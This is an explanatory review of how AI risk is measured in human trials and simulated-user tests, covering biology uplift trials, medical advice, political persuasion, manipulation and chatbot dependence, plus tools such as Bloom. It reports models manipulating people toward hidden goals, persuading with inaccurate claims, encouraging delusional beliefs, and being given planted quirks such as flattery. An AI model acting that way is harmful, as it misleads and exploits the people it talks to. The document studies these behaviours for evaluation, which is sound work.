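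Small numbers make the result hard to repeat, even if nothing else changes. If AI really doubled the success rate from 6% to 12%, the AI group in a trial the size of Active Site's would still have no more successes than the control group about 12% of the time. Individual tasks and intermediate steps give steadier results when success is neither rare nor nearly universal. Cell culture and many of the steps met that condition in this trial, but fewer than one in five people succeeded at assembling DNA, producing the virus or measuring RNA.

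### Nine challenges from people who run these trials

The studies discussed in RAND's interviews covered biology, cybersecurity, medicine, software and other fields, and had from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. Paskov and colleagues identified nine challenges and sorted them by the kind of validity they threaten. The table sorts them by whether they mainly make a trial harder to extend, to repeat, or both.

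| Challenge | What makes it difficult | What it hinders |
|---|---|---|
| Covering the possible routes to harm | A trial tests only a few routes, and finding no effect there doesn't rule out the others | Scaling |
| Recruiting the right people | Specialists are expensive, and researchers can't recruit real attackers | Scaling |
| Keeping the model the same | Providers change models and filters, sometimes without notice | Repetition |
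| Differences in skill with AI | Results depend on how well people use AI, and this changes over time | Repetition |
| Participants' expectations | People know whether they have AI, and their beliefs about it may affect how they work | Repetition |
| Incomplete reporting | Security and commercial secrecy keep details of the method from other teams | Repetition |
| Choosing the control condition | Ordinary tools increasingly include AI, so the right comparison varies by setting and date | Both |
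| Leaks between groups | Controls may use AI secretly or pick up advice from people who have it | Both |
| Interpreting results across models and time | Each result belongs to one date and set of models, and updating it takes new people | Both |

In July and August 2025, RAND interviewed 16 of the 53 people it had approached. Only one of the 16 worked at an AI company, so the list may miss problems that arise inside companies.

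The two main obstacles to scaling are more serious for the most worrying scenarios. METR expects studies of whether AI helps teams of experts to be much harder than its novice trial, because experts are harder to recruit and success at original research is harder to define. Experts also differ more from one another than novices do. Researchers could account for this by having each expert do one task with AI and a similar one without it, then comparing that person's two results. Ten of the participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues alternated in this way. This design needs fewer people, but what someone learns from AI on the first task may help them on the second.

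The effects of participants' expectations are hard to remove because researchers cannot give the control group a convincing fake chatbot. In the Active Site trial, the control group became more convinced over time that AI would have helped them, while the AI group became less convinced that it was helping. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, which is some evidence that resentment among the controls did not distort the result. A later trial might recruit people with quite different expectations.

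Poor reporting is the most direct obstacle to repeating these trials. For proprietary or security reasons, researchers did not expect to publish three of the 16 studies that RAND discussed. One interviewee said that developers' published summaries often leave out whether participants had a day or a week for the task, and whether they answered multiple-choice questions or wrote a plan.

### Models that change during a trial

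Paskov and colleagues regard changes in the model as the only challenge on the list with little or no precedent in earlier kinds of trial. A drug stays the same throughout a trial unless the manufacturer alters it, but AI providers can update their systems without notice. One interviewee had seen a model start refusing more requests while its name stayed the same, and the team could no longer get the earlier version.

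If the AI model is updated during a trial, the effect on the trial depends on which participants get the new version. If everyone in the AI group gets it at once, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but the result describes a changing service instead of a fixed model. If only some participants get it, or if people join the trial at different times, the AI group has received a mixture of treatments. Both problems are more likely in longer trials.

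Active Site deliberately added new models during its trial, making GPT-5 available for the last 12 of the 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. This matched what a real user could have done, and everyone in the AI group got access on the same day, but it is impossible to tell how much any one model contributed to the result. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through data collection. Only 11% of participants used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results.

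A second team following the rule "give people the best models available" would therefore have to use different models. If its result differed, the cause might be the models, the participants or chance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* instead recommends fixing the model version in advance. This makes the trial easier to repeat while the provider keeps that version available, but the model may be out of date by the time the results appear.

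### Control groups with AI within reach

In a drug trial, people in the control group usually can't get the drug. In a trial of AI, they can open a chatbot on their own phones. If they do, they gain some of the same help and the difference between the groups shrinks. If c is the share of the control group that secretly gets the full benefit of AI, then roughly:

measured difference ≈ (1 − c) × true difference

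Active Site blocked AI tools on the laptops and the network, including the AI summaries in search results. In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the control group said they had sometimes used AI to help with the study. Even if all four had gained the full benefit, a true difference of 15 points would have shrunk only to about 14. If 30% of the group had used AI, the difference would have shrunk to 10.5 points, and the trial would have needed about twice as many people to detect it.

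An exit survey may miss people who don't want to admit breaking the rules. Zhang and colleagues logged the use of AI on their own platform but could not rule out its use elsewhere. They argue that most participants doing the written tasks had little reason to cheat, because they worked on site for an hourly wage and got no reward for correct answers. A bonus for success would make participants try harder, as a real attacker might, but would give the control group a reason to use AI, a trade-off that RAND's interviewees also noticed.

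Even with better enforcement, researchers still have to choose the right comparison. Internet access with every AI feature blocked reasonably represented life without chatbots in 2022, but fewer people use the internet that way each year. Comparing a new model with older public ones would show what the new release adds, but a series of small steps could hide a large change. If five releases in a row each raised novices' success by four points, the total rise would be 20 points, yet trials with 77 people per group would probably miss every step. The comparison with no AI remains useful for tracking that total, even as it becomes less realistic.

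The materials given to the control group can affect a trial's result as much as access to AI. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, everyone received the key scientific paper for one virology task. The control group scored 58% on it and the AI group 53%, while the AI group did better on the other seven sets of tasks. The researchers suspect that AI had mainly helped people find the right literature, which was unnecessary when they already had the paper. Repeating the trial with different materials could therefore lead to a different conclusion about the same model.

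### The growing skill of users

An uplift study measures a person and a model together, so the result can change when people get better at using AI. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models alone often scored higher than novices using them. On a set of molecular biology questions, for example, novices with AI averaged 25%, while models alone averaged 49%. The models evidently had knowledge that the novices failed to get from them.

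The Active Site trial showed signs of the same problem in the laboratory. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, even though a model might have spotted something wrong in a photograph of their work. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Better habits might not have changed much, since people who used AI more, or uploaded more pictures, were no more likely to succeed at cell culture.

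This makes it hard to compare trials run in different years. In a 2027 trial, the models would be better than in 2025, but the participants would also have had two more years of practice with chatbots. To separate these effects, the organisers could give one new group the 2025 models and another the 2027 models, alongside a control group. The difference between the two AI groups would show the effect of better models, and comparing the old models' results across the two trials would show how much users had changed. This design would require 50% more participants than a trial with two groups, and works only if the old models are still available.

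Whether participants' lack of skill at using AI is a flaw depends on the trial's purpose. One of RAND's interviewees distinguished how well people can use AI today from how well they might use the same model a few years after release. A trial with ordinary novices measures the first. The second matters more when a company is about to release a model it can't withdraw. To estimate it, organisers would need to train participants much more thoroughly, and they would still be guessing at techniques that no one has discovered yet.

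### Description or statistical power

Given these difficulties, some researchers doubt that uplift studies should test for a statistically significant effect. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five used ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five used the internet alone. On the first attempt at a three-day procedure, three people with AI and one without it finished. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time.

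Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies". They argue that participants differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure. They would rather record in detail what people do at each stage and where they go wrong. In early trials, for example, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no such button, which a success rate would not have revealed. This also suggested a possible safeguard, in which models refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment.

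The trial guidelines, by contrast, treat adequate power as a condition for trusting a result, because governments and companies use such studies to decide whether to release a model or add safeguards. For a new causal claim, the guidelines set a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. At 80% power, that would raise the number of people needed per group from about 81 to 137 to detect a 15-point rise, and from about 515 to 875 to detect a five-point rise.

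The two sides do agree on some points. The guidelines also recommend reporting the size of an effect with its uncertainty, rather than a simple verdict of significant or not. Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that larger studies are better, other things being equal. A trial can also serve both purposes. Hong and colleagues registered and tested a main outcome, but they also kept chat logs and search histories, which showed that participants got usable instructions for cell culture but struggled with assembling DNA, where the models often suggested the wrong sequences and supplies.

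They still disagree about what the study is for. Romero-Severson and colleagues say that regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. If so, a developer may learn more from closely observing ten people than from an inconclusive test. But their argument from human variety is weak, because variety is the reason to randomise and to recruit more people. A company that wants to claim its model adds little risk also needs an estimate precise enough to rule out a large effect, which a description of ten people can't provide.

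Their alternative rule for choosing a sample size doesn't fill that gap. It sets the size of the AI group at one divided by the chance that an attacker gives up after a failed attempt. For a determined attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, the AI group would have 100 people. Romero-Severson and colleagues reason that the study should be able to detect a success that happens about 1% of the time. But, as with rare faults in red teaming, 100 people could easily produce no such success, and about 300 are needed for a 95% chance of seeing one. It is also unclear why an attacker's chance of giving up should equal the rate at which AI helps people succeed.

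They also recommend dividing a procedure into stages that each participant can attempt even after failing the one before, which would help both kinds of study. In the Active Site trial, people had to succeed at cell culture before they could try to produce the virus, so the trial yielded less information about the later task. Independent stages would give data from everyone at every stage and show where AI helps. But such a trial would no longer measure how many people could complete the whole sequence. Active Site used that as its main outcome because failure at any core task would stop an attacker.

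A descriptive pilot is also useful before a large trial, though not for estimating a low success rate. If none of ten people succeed, the true rate could be as high as 26%. With 100 people and a true rate of 6.6%, the standard error would be about 2.5 points, which is precise enough for planning. The Active Site trial has now provided an estimate this precise for novices without AI, which METR counts as one of the trial's main benefits. A team planning a similar trial can start from 6.6% instead of 18.8%, as long as the tasks, the time allowed and the kind of participants stay the same.

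## Online trials with members of the public

Hong and colleagues needed 39 laboratory sessions to find out whether AI helps novices with biology. Many other safety questions concern things that ordinary people do on a screen in a few minutes, such as asking about a symptom or discussing a policy. A recruitment platform can supply thousands of adults for studies of these questions, and software can assign them to groups, run the conversations and record the results.

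### Where the medical advice got lost

In their medical trial, Bean and colleagues scored both the course of action participants chose and the conditions they named. The team collected 600 responses for each of the three models tested (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) and 600 from the control group. Most people in the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.

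The models did better alone than people did when using them. Given the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in under 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in under 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people with AI, but had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). For example, multiplying the odds by 1.76 would raise a success rate of 33% to about 46%.

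The researchers also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows how much information went missing at each step.

| Relevant condition named | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the model, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| During the conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the user's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

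On average, success fell by about 26 percentage points when the model worked from a conversation with a user instead of the full scenario, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the user's final answer. Users' failure to carry the model's advice into their answers therefore reduced success more than the model's incomplete information did.

To see why, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's opening message left out important symptoms, and the user added more later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In another, a model gave a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number, though all the participants lived in the UK.

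Users then had to choose among the models' suggestions. The models offered 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were relevant. Users listed 1.33 on average, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they picked out the relevant suggestions only slightly better than chance.

Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o, which told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the person who got the right advice had said that the headache came on suddenly. Bean and colleagues present the advice as inconsistent, given how similar the messages were. But sudden onset is an important warning sign, so the model may have been reacting to a real difference, though a doctor would have asked the other person about it.

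### What exams and simulated patients predicted

Bean and colleagues tested whether two cheaper methods could have predicted these results. For each model and scenario, they compared the model's score on the matched exam questions with its users' performance, giving 30 pairs of scores. The exam score was higher than users' accuracy in choosing a course of action in 26 pairs, and higher than their accuracy in naming conditions in all 30. The researchers describe the exam scores and the results with users as "largely uncorrelated", so the exam scores also didn't predict which scenarios users would do poorly on.

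Some of this lack of correlation may be noise. The number of matched exam questions ranged from 40 for pneumonia to six for tinnitus. If a model gets 80% of questions right in the long run, its score on a set of six would have a standard error of about 16 percentage points. The comparison is good evidence that a high exam score doesn't guarantee good results with users, but weaker evidence that the two are unrelated.

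The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which they told to play a patient without medical knowledge. They ran ten conversations for each model and scenario. The simulated patients chose the right action in 57.3% of conversations and named a relevant condition in 60.7%, better than real people on both measures. Their choices also varied far too little, since in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right action or none did.

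To measure how well the simulation predicted human results, Bean and colleagues calculated a regression slope for each model. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients did ten points better on a scenario, people did ten points better too. A slope of 0 would mean no relationship.

| Model | Slope for choosing an action | Slope for naming conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
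| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

They call the simulation only weakly predictive for choosing an action and find no relationship for naming conditions. But a slope can be low even when the correlation is high. Because the simulated scores were nearly all 0% or 100%, a slope of 0.33 means that people did about 33 percentage points better on scenarios that simulated patients always got right than on those they always got wrong. If the ranges in the table are ordinary 95% intervals based on ten scenarios, the slopes for choosing an action correspond to correlations of roughly 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. These correlations are unreliable with only ten scenarios, but they suggest that the simulation could help a team choose which scenarios to test on people, even though it greatly overestimated how well people would do.

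### Repeating the medical trial

All three models date from 2024, and current ones are much stronger. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher benchmark scores will lead to better results with users or just widen the gap between scores and results. A newer model might ask more follow-up questions and so learn of symptoms that users leave out, but it would still have to get users to act on its advice.

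Another team could test this fairly easily, because the scenarios, data and code are public. People also tend to finish a task this short. Of roughly 1,400 people who reached the scenarios, 101 dropped out, and the dropouts were spread evenly across the groups.

However, the result would not be directly comparable with the original. Bean and colleagues wrote new scenarios so that no model could have been trained on them, but newer models may have been, since the scenarios are now published. The control group would also differ, because few search engines included AI summaries in their results in autumn 2024, whereas people told to use their normal sources today might well read one. To address these problems, a new team could commission new scenarios, which requires doctors, and record what the control group reads.

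### Tens of thousands of political conversations

Persuasion is even better suited to online trials because it needs no answer key. Researchers ask people how strongly they agree with a statement before and after talking to a model. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) did this with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured the effect as the difference in final opinion between people a model tried to persuade and a control group that had no such conversation.

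The study was large enough to compare models and instructions as well as to show that persuasion happened. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a conversation than in a 200-word written message, so a test in which people only read model outputs would have underestimated its influence.

The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved participants' opinions by 8.6 points on a 100-point scale, and the March 2025 version moved them by 11.8. In a direct comparison, the gap was 3.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues predicted from their data on model size that training a model with 100 times the computing power of the largest current ones would add 3.2 points. An update that left the product's name unchanged made about as much difference as the predicted effect of that increase in scale. Another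 team therefore couldn't repeat the study knowing only that participants used "GPT-4o".

Small effects were less consistent between experiments, even with samples this large. The researchers built software that predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive and sent that one. For commercial models, this had no detectable effect in the second experiment (−0.08 points) but a clear one in the third (0.80 points). The two experiments used partly different models, which may explain the difference.

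### Why attitudes are easier to study than rare successes

Opinion trials can detect such differences partly because every participant contributes useful information. In the biology trial, the main result depended on the nine people who completed the core tasks. When the outcome is a score on a scale, the approximate sample size for 80% power is:

people per group ≈ 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ difference to detect)²

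Suppose final opinions have a standard deviation of 33 points. Detecting a five-point difference would take about 680 people per group. If the researchers also know each person's initial opinion, and it has a correlation of 0.8 with the final one, they can remove most of the variation that existed before the conversation. This leaves a standard deviation of about 20 points, so the trial needs about 250 people per group.

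Researchers can't do this when the outcome has no meaningful starting value. In a novice trial, for example, the outcome is whether a person finishes a laboratory procedure, which nobody could do at the start.

### AI against skilled human persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared AI with people who are good at persuasion. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four experiments with 6,923 participants, who held 18,978 conversations, each with one of six models or a human persuader, without being told which. The first three experiments covered ten UK policy issues, and the table shows how much further AI moved opinions than each group of people did.

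| Human persuaders | AI's advantage |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 4.1 points |

The advantage held on all ten issues, ranging from 3.0 to 9.6 points, and was statistically significant in 45 of 49 subgroups of participants. The AI's own effect was also similar in all three experiments. This is good evidence of repeatability but weaker evidence of reproducibility, because the experiments shared a team, platform and set of issues, and many participants took part several times. In the first three experiments, 4,055 people supplied 16,088 conversations.

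The size of the advantage is less certain than its direction. With a different statistical model, the gap between AI and the uncoached debaters was 6.0 points instead of 4.6. That change is almost as large as the effect of two four-hour coaching sessions, which reduced the gap from 6.0 to 4.1.

The advantage also depended on the interface. AI normally replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while debaters took around 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made AI reply at a human pace and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Another team using the same models and issues could get a much smaller effect if its chat window limited reply length.

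In the 2025 experiments, models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims. The same pattern appeared in the 2026 experiments for both models and human persuaders, with different participants and mostly newer models. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants mostly could not tell them apart. Some researchers worked on both sets of experiments, so an independent test would still be valuable.

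In the fourth experiment, the researchers measured behaviour by letting participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with an unrelated conversation, AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person and canvassers by 6.6 pence. AI clearly raised more, but the claim that it was more than three times as effective is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could have been between 1.5 and 11.6 pence.

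Participants earned about £12 an hour, compared with £140 for canvassers. A team could add a new model without rehiring the canvassers, as long as it also retested one of the old models to check that participants still responded the same way. Hackenburg and colleagues published the data and code behind their results but only 24 example conversations, partly because annotated transcripts could help someone train a more persuasive model. Other researchers can therefore check the statistics but cannot read most of what the persuaders wrote.

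### Manipulation across subjects and countries

Google DeepMind has run similar trials of manipulation, which it defines as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. The researchers tested one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on public policy, investment and health supplements.

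The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as promoting a risky fund. For some participants, they also told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear. For others, they instead told it not to deceive. A control group read cards that argued for one side. Afterwards, participants could act on their views by, for example, signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. The funds, charities and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers explained this at the end. They could not ethically let people come to real harm, so the trials measure willingness to take small risks.

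Results from one topic did not predict those from another. On investment, the model changed beliefs more than the cards did and persuaded more people to stake their bonus. On policy, it changed beliefs and made people more willing to sign a petition, but did not increase donations. On health, it was more effective than the cards only at reversing people's preferences, and only when told to manipulate. Without that instruction, it was worse than the cards at strengthening preferences people already had.

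The cards may explain part of this pattern. In the health study, the researchers presented the cards as reviews from a focus group, and the cards were unusually persuasive, which left the model less room to outperform them. The researchers would need equally persuasive cards in all three subjects to separate the effect of the subject from that of the control condition.

The comparison between countries has a similar weakness. Akbulut and colleagues found that people in India differed significantly from those in the UK or US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while more than half of the comparisons between the UK and US showed no significant difference. They conclude that results from one region may not apply elsewhere. But these tests compared how often people changed their beliefs or took an action, without subtracting the effect of the cards in each country. If people in one country are generally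 more willing to donate, their results will differ even if AI has the same effect everywhere. The policies also differed between countries. Testing in each country where people will use a system is sensible, but these figures don't measure how much the effect of AI varies.

The researchers also tried a possible automated shortcut, using an AI judge to count manipulative tactics in the policy conversations. The judge found them in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had asked the model to manipulate people, and in 8.8% when they had not. Yet the two versions were about equally effective at changing people's beliefs and behaviour on policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less persuasion, but may not have caused it, because the model may have turned to them when someone was already resisting. A benchmark that counted manipulative tactics would have ranked the two versions very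 differently from a trial that measured their effects.

### Harms that need weeks

A company can test persuasion in an afternoon, but loneliness and dependence develop over weeks or months. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial that accompanied Phang and colleagues' analysis of ChatGPT logs. The researchers asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice with personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

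The researchers enrolled 2,539 people, but only 981 completed the study and met its requirements. Paying those 981 people $100 each cost about $98,000, roughly 25 times what Bean and colleagues paid their participants in total. The table compares participant losses in the online trials.

| Task | Time from start to last measurement | Participants lost |
|---|---|---|
| Up to two medical scenarios | One sitting | 7% |
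| A conversation with a persuader | One sitting | 3.5% to 5% |
| A survey after that conversation (first three persuasion experiments) | 5 to 10 months | 31% |
| Daily chatbot use, with daily and weekly surveys | 4 weeks | 61% |

The figures aren't strictly comparable. For instance, Fang and colleagues excluded people who missed three days in a row or sent too few messages, and their 61% includes those people. The table suggests that demanding tasks lose more people than long waits do, since a single survey months later kept more participants than four weeks of daily tasks.

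Dropout on this scale can distort the result, and recruiting more people does not correct the error. Suppose that 20% of the people who start a trial become dependent on the chatbot. If half of them finish, compared with 35% of everyone else, the researchers will find dependence in 26% of those who remain. If dependent users are instead more likely to leave than other users, the researchers will underestimate dependence.

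After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, the researchers found that people using either voice were slightly less lonely than those using text, by 0.03 or 0.04 points on a four-point scale. But the type of chatbot itself affected how long people used it, which ranged from 4.35 minutes a day with text to 6.16 with the expressive voice. Adjusting for something the treatment has changed can undo part of the balance that random assignment creates, so even these comparisons need caution.

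Heavier users ended the study lonelier and more dependent. As with chat logs, this doesn't show whether heavy use was the cause, because the researchers had not assigned anyone to it. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one was better or worse than going without. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across all groups, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could have caused this.

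Most participants used the chatbot little more than the study required, averaging 5.3 minutes a day, which is a short time for a study of dependence. The researchers could have asked for more use, but a trial can't deliberately push people into the pattern that most worries its designers. Because the researchers had a duty to protect participants, they watched for extreme use and supplied details of mental health support.

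Researchers can sometimes study longer periods cheaply by contacting participants again. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people who had taken part in their first three persuasion experiments 5 to 10 months earlier. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also checked donations after about four and a half months and found no lasting effect from either AI or the human persuaders. The registered plan did not include this follow-up.

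The decline also makes lasting effects harder to measure. With a standard deviation of 20 points, a trial needs about 40 people per group to detect an effect of 12.9 points, but about 1,740 to detect one of 1.9 points. This kind of follow-up also measures only what remains of a few short conversations, so it cannot show the effects of talking to the same chatbot every day for six months.

A study that long would also be more exposed to model updates. In seven months, the product could change as much as GPT-4o did between August 2024 and March 2025.

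### What lets a human test scale

How a team frames the question matters more than the subject. For example, parts of the question "Is this chatbot safe for patients?" need very different studies.

| Question | Who must take part | When the outcome appears | How researchers record it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people choose the right level of care after using it? | Ordinary adults | Within minutes | Software compares the choice with doctors' answers |
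| Does it talk people into buying a useless supplement? | Ordinary adults | Within minutes | Software records a small purchase |
| Do regular users stop seeing their doctor? | People with a continuing illness | After months | Surveys or medical records |
| Do fewer patients die when doctors use it? | Doctors and their patients | After months or years | Medical records |

The first two need only ordinary adults, a short task and an outcome that software can score. They also have harmless stand-ins, such as an imaginary headache or a £1 bonus. Once a team has built such a trial, most of the cost of running it again is participants' pay. Extending it to another country takes new work, because a course of action that is right in the UK may not exist elsewhere.

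*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a trade-off between outcomes that researchers can clearly attribute to a model and those with more clinical meaning, such as mortality, which many other things affect. Random assignment makes it much easier to tell whether the model caused a difference, but trials that measure rare outcomes still need very large samples. If 1% of patients die and AI reduces that to 0.9%, a trial would need about 148,000 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need even more if it assigned whole hospitals instead of individual patients, because patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes.

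A team can avoid most of this cost by measuring an earlier step, as Bean and colleagues did with the choice of care. That works if the earlier step leads to the later one. Someone who picks "ambulance" in an online form may hesitate to call one in a real emergency, and a small shift in opinion may fade before election day. Researchers need at least one slower study to find out how well the earlier step predicts the later one. If it predicts it well, they can measure the earlier step for each new model and repeat the slower study only when the product or its users have changed substantially.

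## Simulated users in place of people

Interactive tests are slow and expensive mainly because people have to hold the conversations. In a simulated test, a language model talks to the system under test in place of a person, so researchers don't have to recruit, pay or protect participants. Another model usually judges the transcript.

Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, used this method to measure how often chatbots act like people, for example by expressing empathy or claiming to have had a childhood. Their test has four steps:

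1. Give the simulated user a goal. The researchers wrote 120 opening questions and used a model to adapt each one to eight situations, such as planning a trip or recovering from burnout. This produced 960 opening messages.
2. Tell a model to play the user. Gemini 1.5 Pro received the situation, the opening message and instructions to write briefly, avoid flattery and stay in character. Some runs added a persona, such as a lonely person seeking reassurance or a sceptic who challenges advice.
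3. Let the two models talk. Each conversation lasted five turns.
4. Have other models judge the replies. Three judge models looked for 13 behaviours in each reply, and software counted a fourteenth, the use of first-person pronouns. A behaviour counted as present if at least two judges found it.

The judges gave 561,600 verdicts on each chatbot, far more than a team could collect from people. Testing another chatbot takes only more model queries, so it costs little more than running a benchmark. Repeating the test is slightly harder, because the simulated user's messages depend on the chatbot's replies, so two runs can produce different conversations. The team also has to keep the simulated user, the judges and the chatbot the same.

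### Bloom

In December 2025, Anthropic released Bloom, an open-source tool that measures how often a model shows a particular behaviour. The researcher describes the behaviour in a configuration file called a seed. One model then works out what to look for, invents scenarios likely to bring out the behaviour, and plays the user in each scenario. A judge model scores every transcript from 1 to 10, and Bloom reports the share that scored 7 or more.

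One of Anthropic's four published tests covers "delusional sycophancy", or encouraging a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs. For example, a simulated user might claim to communicate telepathically with a pet. Anthropic ran 100 five-turn conversations three times on each of 16 models. The rate was 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 88% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All four tests took only a few days to design and generate. The other three involve little user simulation, since two have no user and one is a single question and answer.

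Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, scored 40 transcripts by hand to check the models used as judges. Claude Opus 4.1's scores matched theirs best, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86 (95% interval roughly 0.73 to 0.93), where 1 means that both rank the transcripts in the same order. Other judges did much worse, including GPT-5 at 0.47, so the result applies only to Bloom with Opus 4.1 as the judge. The transcripts covered 12 behaviours, with three or four transcripts each, so the judge could be poor at recognising one behaviour and still have a high overall correlation.

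A high correlation also doesn't show that the judge is as strict as a person. If the judge scored every transcript two points too high, the order would stay the same but more transcripts would reach 7. Gupta and colleagues partly addressed this by checking that Opus and the human scorers agreed most on very low and very high scores.

More importantly, this comparison did not test the simulated user. The human scorers and the judge read the same simulated conversations, so they could agree perfectly even if no real person would write the simulated user's messages. Their agreement also does not show how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth for this.

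The other main check was to give models hidden instructions to behave oddly, for example by flattering the user. Bloom separated the altered model from the normal one for nine of ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the normal model already showed about as often as the altered one. Bloom can therefore detect large differences, at least when the researcher knows what to look for.

Repeated runs from the same seed usually gave similar rates, but changing the model that played the user could change the result substantially. One quirk made a model grow more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The model with this quirk differed from the normal model by about six points on the ten-point scale when other models played the user, but by only about one point when GPT-5 did. Anthropic therefore asks researchers to cite the seed with every result.

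### The User-Sim Index

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared simulated users with people on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent helps airline and retail customers. A language model normally plays the customer. In this study, 451 people played the customer, in three separate groups that each covered all 165 tasks. The researchers then ran 31 simulators through the same tasks with the same agent.

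Their User-Sim Index is the average of six scores, each with a maximum of 100:

index = (style + information + clarification + reactions + outcomes + ratings) ÷ 6

For the first four, software measures features of the messages, such as the share that are polite. If M is the simulator's figure and H is the figure for people, then:

similarity = 2 × (the smaller of M and H) ÷ (M + H) × 100

For example, 49% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a similarity of 48. 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, which gives a similarity of 7. The outcome score measures how closely the agent's success rate with a simulator matches its success rate with people on tasks of similar difficulty. The ratings score compares answers to a questionnaire about the conversation.

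| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5 | HumanLM-opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 30.1 |
| Information given | 97.9 | 86.6 | 73.7 | 19.5 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 73.2 | 38.5 |
| Reactions to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 73.4 | 50.7 |
| Task outcomes | 91.9 | 88.1 | 89.8 | 80.8 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 74.5 | 61.6 |
| Overall index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 72.4 | 46.9 |

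The figures for people show how closely the human groups matched one another. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of any simulator. HumanLM-opinion is one of four models that other researchers trained specifically to imitate people.

Simulators tended to write longer and more polite messages than people, give more details at once and complain less. This usually made the agent's job easier. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. But results with some simulators were much closer to those with people. When GPT-4o played the customer, the agent's success rates differed from those with people by an average of 9.6 points across difficulty levels, compared with 8.1 points between groups of people.

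Simulators were less reliable when they rated the conversation. GPT-5.1, which Zhou and colleagues studied in detail, overrated the agent's human-likeness by 55% of the scale and its overall quality by 18%. It rated task completion slightly lower than people did. A team measuring trust or satisfaction should therefore not replace people's answers with a simulator's.

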